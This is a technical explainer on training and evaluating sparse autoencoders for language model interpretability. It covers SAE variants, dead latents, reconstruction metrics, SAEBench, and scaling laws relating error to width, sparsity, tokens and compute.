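# Width, training tokens and data in sparse autoencoders for language models, and how to compare results

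## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its trainer must choose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers that the language model computed while reading some text, and approximates it with a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Researchers look at which pieces of text activate each direction, and can often label the direction, for example as "Korean text" or "female first names". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

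The trainer of an SAE must choose how many directions it has, how many tokens to train it on and which text those tokens come from. The SAEs in this section were trained on anywhere from 500 million to 40 billion tokens.

### Why decompose activations at all

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still often use for experiments, the main activation at each layer has 768 numbers.

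Interpreting such a vector one number at a time, by finding what makes each one large, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, called "polysemantic", are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier study from the same group, lists the first-layer neurons of language models among the extreme cases.

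The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a direction (a particular mixture of neurons), and these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most properties are absent from most tokens. A property represented this way is called a feature. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

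If the hypothesis holds, sparsity also makes the features recoverable. A vector of 768 numbers can be written as a sum of 20,000 directions in endless ways, but in far fewer ways if the sum can use only 30 of those directions.

### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, called latents. The number $m$ is the SAE's width. The SAE computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

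The first equation is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and its row $i$ is the direction that latent $i$ detects. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ turns most of the $m$ results into zeros, and $z$ holds what is left: one non-negative value per latent. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the direction that latent $i$ writes, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is just $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. (Some versions skip the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder, which changes nothing except the value of $b_{\text{enc}}$.)

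Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(z)$ penalizes using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The last term, which has a small weight $\alpha$, is optional and mainly addresses latents that have stopped working. Several SAE types drop the penalty and use $\sigma$ to set latents to zero. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

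Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. The widest SAE had 24,576 latents, or 32 for every number in the activation, and its encoder and decoder matrices each had about 19 million entries. They tried L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. Even at an L0 of 64, more than 99.7% of the widest SAE's latents are zero on an average token.

### Five ways to get sparsity

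The classic recipe sets $\sigma$ to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and sets $S(z)$ to the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values. The L1 norm provides a gradient that training can use, but it penalises the size of the values as well as how many are nonzero, so the nonzero values come out too small and reconstruction gets worse. The trainer also has to hold the decoder columns at length 1 or include their length in the penalty. Otherwise training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder.

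*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, an older method that needs no sparsity penalty. On each token, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$, which the trainer picks in advance.

BatchTopK applies this limit to the batch instead of to each token. With $n$ tokens in a batch, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the batch, so L0 is $k$ on average but varies by token. Bussmann and colleagues saw one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison, because the result for a token should not depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK is still in use, for example for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

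JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which removes weak, spurious activations without shrinking the real ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise L0 itself in *Jumping Ahead*. Because L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient, so they estimate one from the values close to a threshold.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term and can use any of the sparsity methods above. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The method orders the latents and adds up the errors of several nested reconstructions, for example from the first 4,096 latents, the first 8,192 and all 16,384. The first group must reconstruct the input without the later latents, which pushes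 it to learn general concepts. This works against feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific one has taken over. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for female words stops firing on "Lily" once the SAE is wide enough to have a latent for "Lily".

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source training library, now labels the ReLU and TopK versions "legacy". For comparisons, it matters more whether the trainer sets an SAE's L0 directly or finds it out by training. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the trainer chooses $\lambda$, trains the SAE, and then measures the resulting L0. Bussmann and colleagues complain that, as a result, an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU compared SAEs with markedly different sparsity.

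### One token's path through training

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 200 SAEs under a single recipe, which serves as an example here. Suppose the word "Paris" appears in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Gemma 2 2B processes it in a passage of 1,024 tokens and, at layer 12, computes an activation that reflects both "Paris" and the words before it.

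The vector then goes into a buffer with 250,000 others. At each training step, the program draws 2,048 activations from the buffer at random, so that a batch mixes tokens from many passages. The SAE encodes and reconstructs them, and the optimiser adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce the loss. The language model's weights never change. When the buffer is half empty, the program runs the language model on more text to refill it. Training stops after 500 million activations, or roughly 244,000 steps.

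The trainer's choices enter at different points along this path.

| Choice | Where it enters | Setting in SAELens | Value in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | the text that the language model reads | `dataset_path` | the Pile |
| Unique activations | the distinct vectors that the language model computes | none of its own | at most 500 million |
| Token budget | the vectors that the SAE trains on, repeats included | `training_tokens` | 500 million |
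| Width | the size of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ | `d_sae` | 4k, 16k and 65k |
| L0 | the function $\sigma$ or the penalty | `k`, or a penalty coefficient | targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 |

Token budget and the number of unique activations are easy to confuse because they are often equal, as when the language model keeps processing new text and the SAE uses each vector once. The token budget is larger if the trainer saves activations to disk and goes through them more than once. An SAE that makes five passes over 100 million stored activations has a token budget of 500 million but only 100 million unique activations.

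### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and they cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The reported width of an SAE can therefore be much larger than its number of live latents.

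To reduce the number of dead latents, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and use the auxiliary loss term to train dead latents to model the error left by the live ones. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents, 7% of which were dead after training on 40 billion tokens.

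Dead latents can also distort other measurements. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other types. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training method and reported, in a March 2025 update to the SAEBench web page, that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

### Measuring reconstruction

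The plainest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. Its size depends on how large the activations are to begin with, and that differs between models and layers. Gao and colleagues therefore divide by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and report this normalised MSE. Explained variance (EV) is the same information turned round:

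$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 50 and the SAE gives 10, the normalised MSE is 0.2 and the EV is 0.8.

Neither number shows whether the lost part mattered to the language model. Loss recovered tries to. The evaluator runs the language model with reconstructions in place of the real activations and measures its cross-entropy, the standard error for next-token prediction:

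$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ is the error when reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is the error when the activations are set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0, loss recovered is $8.7 / 9.0$, or about 97%.

This measure tends to give high scores, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, but they estimate that GPT-4 running on those reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

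### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Reconstruction scores also cannot show whether two SAEs have found the same things. For that, researchers compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
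| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If we match each latent of A to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and B2 is left unmatched. One-to-one matching gives each latent exactly one partner and selects the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 1.70. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which gives 2.15, even though B2 is only the second most similar latent to A1. Trying every pairing is infeasible for thousands of latents, but the Hungarian method finds the best one without doing so.

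The matching procedure affects how many latents count as shared. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching gives two shared latents out of three, while one-to-one matching gives one. If the two SAEs differ in width, one-to-one matching must leave some latents of the wider one without a partner, however good the match is.

### SAEBench

SAEBench is a public set of eight evaluations, released with the SAEs described above. Karvonen and colleagues wrote it because researchers had justified most new SAE designs almost entirely by their reconstruction at a given L0.

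| Metric | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much next-token performance survives the swap to reconstructions? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages activate it? |
| Sparse probing | Can the single best latent tell whether a text has a known property, such as its language or sentiment? |
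| Feature absorption | How much of a concept such as "starts with S" sits outside the main latents for it? |
| RAVEL | Can a change to some latents make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | If a classifier has mixed up gender and profession, does deleting a few gender latents make it better at profession? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the latents for one category harm the classifier for that category and no other? |
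| Unlearning | Can suppressing some latents remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave unrelated knowledge intact? |

Some of these scores are noisy. Absorption appears in the results as one minus the measured amount, so that higher is better throughout.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs with seven methods, on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They kept the other training settings fixed: every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order, with batches of 2,048 and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. ReLU, JumpReLU and the other penalty-based types may miss the six L0 targets somewhat. Wider SAEs also used more compute on the same data, because the compute per training step grows in proportion to width.

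### Why "better" has no single meaning

An SAE's latents can be checked against the true features when the data is synthetic and those features are known. Bussmann and colleagues built data from a small tree of features with known directions, in which a child feature never appears without its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE with exactly as many latents as features, but the parent's latent was still inactive whenever a child's latent was active, even though the parent feature was present.

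Nobody has such a list for a language model, so every score is a proxy, and reconstruction quality is a particularly misleading one. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate direction for each, yet it would explain nothing. They add that at ordinary widths, too, more latents make low error easier to reach, so MSE is not a fair way to compare SAEs of different widths. Tests on known concepts avoid this problem, but they cover only the concepts for which someone has labelled data, a small part of what the model represents.

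The proxy metrics also rank SAEs differently. At a width of 65k and the usual L0 range, Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs ahead on five of the eight metrics but behind both TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction. A lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher one improves reconstruction and RAVEL scores. Someone who wants to read individual latents could therefore reasonably choose a different SAE from someone who wants to run the model on reconstructions. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

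## How reconstruction error depends on width, tokens and compute

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE's latents are worth reading, but it varies so regularly with width, tokens and compute that a formula fitted to small SAEs can forecast the error of a larger one. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The idea comes from language-model training, where scaling laws help people decide how large a model to train with a given amount of compute.

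Later papers on SAEs build on formulas from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a family of models built like GPT-4, including GPT-4 itself. They measured error as normalised MSE. Their first formula follows an approach that the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, had already tried on a four-layer model.

### Error against compute, and error at convergence

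An SAE's final error depends on when training stops, and Gao and colleagues used two stopping rules. Under the first, they fixed an amount of compute and looked for the lowest error it could buy, whether or not the SAE had finished improving. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks slowly: ten times the compute removes about 18% of it, and halving it takes almost 4,000 times the compute. The smallest SAEs did not fit the curve.

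Under the second rule, they trained each SAE until its error had practically stopped falling, however much compute that took. This gives the best reconstruction their training method can reach at a given width. They consider the first rule "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people want the latents and not the reconstructions. In practice, they would stop training somewhere between the stopping points of the two rules. On GPT-2 small, the error at convergence falls roughly as width to the power −0.26, so doubling the width cuts it by about a sixth.

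The researchers were surprised to find an error floor, since a wide enough SAE can in principle reach zero error. Yet both laws fit much worse without a constant term. They suspect that activations contain a component with little structure for an SAE to find. To test how error on such a component would scale, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations, and found an exponent of only −0.04. Error that falls this slowly would look constant over any practical range of widths, so the "irreducible" error may in fact still be falling.

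### Width and k together

Gao and colleagues also fitted one formula for both width and $k$. With $m$ for the width, as before (they write $n$), their fit for GPT-4 at convergence is

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln m \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln m} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

For any fixed $k$ this has the same shape as before, a power of the width plus a floor. The exponent on width is $-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)$. It gets steeper as $k$ grows, so extra latents help more when the SAE can use more of them at once. The floor also drops as $k$ grows. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

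| $k$ | Exponent on width | Floor | Error at 16,384 latents | Error at 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 64 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Quadrupling $k$ lowers the error more than quadrupling the width does. An SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 128$ has a lower error than one with 65,536 latents and $k = 32$, and uses about a quarter of the training compute per token. If two SAEs differ in both width and L0, we can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of the extra width by comparing their errors.

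The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the activation's number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the two approach each other. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the error starts to deviate from the formula around $k = 256$. By $k = 512$, the error hardly depends on width, and many latents are active on a large share of tokens. Such an SAE is more like principal component analysis, which describes data by the few directions with the most variance, than like a sparse dictionary.

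The coefficients are also specific to one layer of one model. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at the same $k$, and that error falls more slowly with width in these models. Within GPT-2 small, error rises from layer to layer until near the end of the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses Gao and colleagues' formula, including the floor, but points out that they fitted it at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. It studies how the fit varies across layers and proposes that the geometry of the activations predicts the differences. For a new model or layer, the form of the law will probably carry over better than its coefficients.

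The shape of the curve of reconstruction error against width depends somewhat on the type of SAE. Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 128, error falls faster with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. The gap between two SAE types measured at one width therefore can't be assumed to hold at other widths.

### Tokens, learning rate and batch size

The number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows more slowly than its width. Gao and colleagues estimate that it grows as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $m$ is the width, so an SAE four times as wide needs about 2.3 to 2.5 times the tokens. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536 and a range of learning rates, convergence took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens. The individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the tokens needed depend on the learning rate and Gao and colleagues tried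 only a coarse set of learning rates.

This trend cannot continue forever. If tokens grow more slowly than width, each latent learns from fewer tokens as width increases, and would eventually learn from almost none. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but do not know at what width the trend breaks. Their law also does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, which *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats as separate variables.

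The learning rate has to change with width too. The largest learning rate at which training still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. SAEBench used a single learning rate for widths from 4k to 65k, although by this rule the limit for its widest SAEs was a quarter of the limit for its narrowest. That learning rate may therefore have suited some widths better than others. The best learning rate for reaching convergence is also about a quarter of the best one for a fixed compute budget.

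Batch size is another reason not to copy token budgets from one study to another. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs used batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier work had used 2,048 or 4,096, because large batches are easier to spread over many processors. With batches that large, SAEBench's 500 million tokens would allow only 3,800 updates, compared with 244,000 at a batch size of 2,048. Batch size strongly affects the error at a fixed amount of compute, though it barely affects the error at convergence once the other settings suit it.

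Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the passage. Gao and colleagues gave the language model passages of only 64 tokens and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. An SAE evaluated on long passages may therefore look worse than one evaluated on short passages, even if both have the same width and training.

### What a wider SAE costs

An SAE has about $2dm$ weights, $dm$ in the encoder and $dm$ in the decoder. Processing one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or $4dm$ operations. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many, $8dm$, so training takes roughly $12dm$ operations per token.

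In Gemma 2 2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Training on 500 million tokens, the SAEBench budget, then costs:

| | 16k latents (16,384) | 65k latents (65,536) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 75 million | 302 million |
| Operations per token | 0.45 billion | 1.81 billion |
| Operations for 500 million tokens | $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Tokens affordable with $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations | 500 million | 125 million |

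Training both SAEs on equal tokens favours the wider one by giving it four times the compute, but handicaps it by leaving it further from convergence. To get equally close, it would need 2.3 times the tokens and about nine times the compute of the narrower SAE. Comparisons at equal compute can therefore give different results.

Software can reduce the compute by skipping most of the multiplications, because almost all latents are zero on any given token. Only the encoder's forward pass has to use every weight, and it accounts for $2dm$ of the $12dm$ operations, which gives Gao and colleagues' theoretical saving of up to six times. Both SAEs then need less compute, but the ratio between them stays at about four.

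The second is running the language model to produce the activations. Running Gemma 2 2B up to layer 12 takes very roughly 2 billion operations per token, more than training either SAE on those activations. A trainer who generates new activations for each SAE uses about one and a half times as much total compute for the wider one, rather than four times as much. A trainer who stores the activations, or feeds the same ones to several SAEs, gets closer to the fourfold ratio.

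### How to divide compute between latents and steps

With a fixed amount of compute, training an SAE with more latents means training it for fewer steps. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked out how to divide compute between the two before training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained ReLU SAEs of many widths for different numbers of steps and recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute. Their loss adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, so its values are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' errors.

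The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps also rose as power laws, with latents rising somewhat faster. The text gives no exponents, but they must add up to about one because the product of latents and steps determines the compute. With 100 times the compute, the best SAE therefore has more than 10 times the latents and trains for less than 10 times the steps. Templeton and colleagues add that the trend may change at larger compute budgets.

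Gao and colleagues' convergence rule leads to a similar conclusion, though it concerns a different question. If tokens grow as $m^{0.6}$, compute grows as $m^{1.6}$, so 100 times the compute is enough to train an SAE about 18 times as wide on about 5.6 times the tokens. Neither result supports a constant number of tokens per latent.

A slightly wrong split of compute between width and training length seems to raise error only a little, but it can change the SAE in other ways. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents, which uses the same compute, changed the MSE and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. Two ReLU SAEs trained with the same compute can therefore have nearly the same error but very different sparsity. This cannot happen with TopK SAEs, because their L0 is fixed.

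Templeton and colleagues used the analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest of three SAEs. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. They differed greatly in how many of their latents were dead:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

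The widest SAE has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only 4.3 times as many live latents (its effective width). If the share of dead latents grows with width, a scaling law that relates error to total latents will understate how useful extra latents are.

### Why wide SAEs accumulate dead latents

An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a latent learns from the reconstruction error only on tokens where it is active. The average latent is active on a fraction $k/m$ of tokens. With $k = 40$ and 500 million tokens, that is about 1.2 million tokens per latent at a width of 16k, but only 305,000 at 65k. Latents also compete to be active, so one that starts out pointing in a useful direction fires often and improves, while one that starts in a poor direction may never fire enough to improve.

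The L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs makes this worse. In Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan examined the large cluster of almost-dead latents in the wide SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. A replication by Neel Nanda had found that these latents' decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones, while their encoder directions were nearly identical to each other. Templeton and colleagues suggest that these latents never learned a useful output direction. Whenever such a latent fires, training pushes its activation down, so it fires less often and its encoder weights shrink towards zero. The remaining weights are on neurons with a small, steady value across the dataset, where they act as a constant negative offset that keeps the latent off. All the latents in the cluster use the same neurons for this, which explains why their encoder directions match.

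TopK has no such penalty, but a latent that is never among the $k$ largest gets no signal either, so a smaller $k$ should leave more latents dead at the same width. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports this pattern in SAEs trained on text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare documents. With 9,216 latents, 29% were dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$.

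### Keeping latents alive

The remedy that takes the least compute is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then starts out detecting the same direction that it writes, so its output already points roughly the right way when it fires, and training is more likely to keep it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can also start with a weak sparsity penalty. Anthropic raises the penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, so that latents can learn a direction before it takes full effect.

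In April 2024, Anthropic used only these two measures against dead latents, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported 65% dead latents in their widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although they refer readers to the April recipe for their method. A recipe that prevents dead latents in a small SAE may therefore not do so in a very wide one. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, also relies on matched initialisation and a gradual start, without a separate loss for dead latents.

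Resampling, the periodic resetting that Bricken and colleagues used, is more drastic. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes one version. For each latent that has not fired, the program draws a random activation and computes the SAE's reconstruction error vector for it. It scales this vector to length 1 and makes it the latent's new decoder direction, so the latent starts with something the live latents did not capture. It sets the latent's encoder vector to the same direction at a tenth of the length and resets the latent's bias to zero.

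The auxiliary loss does something similar at every training step. Gao and colleagues reconstruct the main reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ as $\hat{e}$, using the 512 dead latents with the largest values, and add $\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$ to the loss with a weight of about 1/32. This gives dead latents a gradient and increases training compute by only about 10%.

In an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss and matched initialisation accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both methods, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. Stopping early can therefore leave more dead latents than a full run would, so an SAE's effective width depends partly on how many tokens it is trained on.

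Work from 2026 mostly confirms that the auxiliary loss helps, but also finds limits. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the loss cut the share of dead latents at $k = 64$ from 29% to 0.4%, though the three runs varied a lot. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes a flaw that appears when many dead latents have negative values before the activation function. A ReLU in the auxiliary path sets these values to zero, which blocks the signal meant to revive the latents. The paper's fix lets a small part of the negative values through. So far the only direct evidence for it is a small synthetic check, in which the gradients returned.

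*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found many dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than the cutoff for counting a latent as dead. The measured share of dead latents therefore depends on how many tokens the evaluator checks, and a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens is hardly more useful than one that never fires.

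### What lower error does not guarantee

The scaling laws predict only reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally improved on their other measures too, but this doesn't follow from the formulas, and some ways of reducing error make the latents worse.

Raising $k$ lowers reconstruction error but can make latents for rare features less sensitive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128), using the same token budget throughout and three random seeds for each combination. At the largest width, going from $k = 32$ to $k = 128$ cut the MSE from 1.35 to 0.89, consistent with Gao and colleagues' law. However, the sensitivity of latents for rare features, which the study tests with paraphrases, fell by 14.8 percentage points on average. Average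 sensitivity differed by only 1.9 points across widths. The study's explanation is that more cases fall close to the TopK cutoff, where a small change in wording can switch a latent off. The share of such cases rose from 10% to 54%. Many studies raise width and $k$ together, and could easily attribute a loss of sensitivity to width when $k$ caused it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how reconstruction error could keep falling as an SAE gets wider, even if it finds few new features. This would undermine the usual assumption that a wider SAE finds more features.

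In their model, training allocates latents among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the SAE assigns $n_i$ latents to it, and the remaining loss on that feature is $L_i(n_i)$. Training minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$ with $m$ latents in total. If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each, so the best strategy is to represent the $m$ most common features. If frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, each added latent represents a new feature and the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.

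Some features may instead be curved shapes in several dimensions, called feature manifolds. The time of day could be one, if a model represented it as a position on a circle. A few latents can reconstruct a circle crudely, and more latents can cover it in shorter arcs. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and saw the loss keep falling for dozens of latents, even though the added latents would not represent new features.

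To see why training might lead to this, suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens and one more latent would reduce the loss on it by 0.1%. The gain is one part in 10,000. A latent for a new feature present on one token in 100,000 can gain at most one part in 100,000, even if it reconstructs that feature perfectly. Adding the latent to the circular feature would therefore reduce the loss more, and the rare feature would not be learned.

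For the general case, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on each feature fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

| | Total loss | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | falls as $m^{-\alpha}$ | grows in proportion to $m$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | falls as $m^{-\beta}$ | grows as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, more slowly than $m$ |

The loss follows a power law in both rows, so a clean scaling law like Gao and colleagues' is no evidence that extra latents find extra features. The same curve could appear if the extra latents represented a few common manifolds instead. In one simulation of this second case, with a single manifold and otherwise simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

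Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs and cannot measure $\alpha$ directly. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, they plotted the latents' firing frequencies in descending order and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That reading is doubtful, because the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes this shallow would make $\alpha$ negative. They also warn that absorption and tiling would distort the frequencies.

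The value of $\beta$ probably matters more, and it depends on geometry. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of only about 0.05. For shapes with some thickness, where a feature can vary in strength as well as direction, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic geometry, and it is their strongest argument against the worry. They also assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which they accept is not true in practice.

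If many latents in a real SAE covered the same low-dimensional shape, their decoder directions would lie very close together. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these neighbours in one SAE with 262,000 latents and found that all of them were dead. An SAE for an image model had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these could simply be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

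## How width and sparsity change the features that are learned

Some of the extra latents in a wide SAE represent features that narrower SAEs miss. Others split up features that a narrower SAE already had, and a general latent can then fail to activate on some tokens where it should, which is hard to notice. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal what the extra latents represent. L0 matters about as much as width here, because it determines how many latents can be used to represent one token.

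### Benchmark scores at three widths

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEBench SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents, all trained on the same number of tokens, and averaged the scores of those with an L0 between 40 and 200. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents, which Google DeepMind had trained with its own recipe. The table shows how greater width affected each score.

| Metric | Most SAEBench types | Matryoshka | Gemma Scope, 16k to 1M |
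|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | better | better |
| Absorption | worse | slightly worse | worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | worse | generally better | worse |

Loss recovered improves only slightly once an SAE is moderately wide. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 small. Loss recovered rose from 96.5% with 6,144 latents to 98.0% with 98,304, both at an L0 of about 44.

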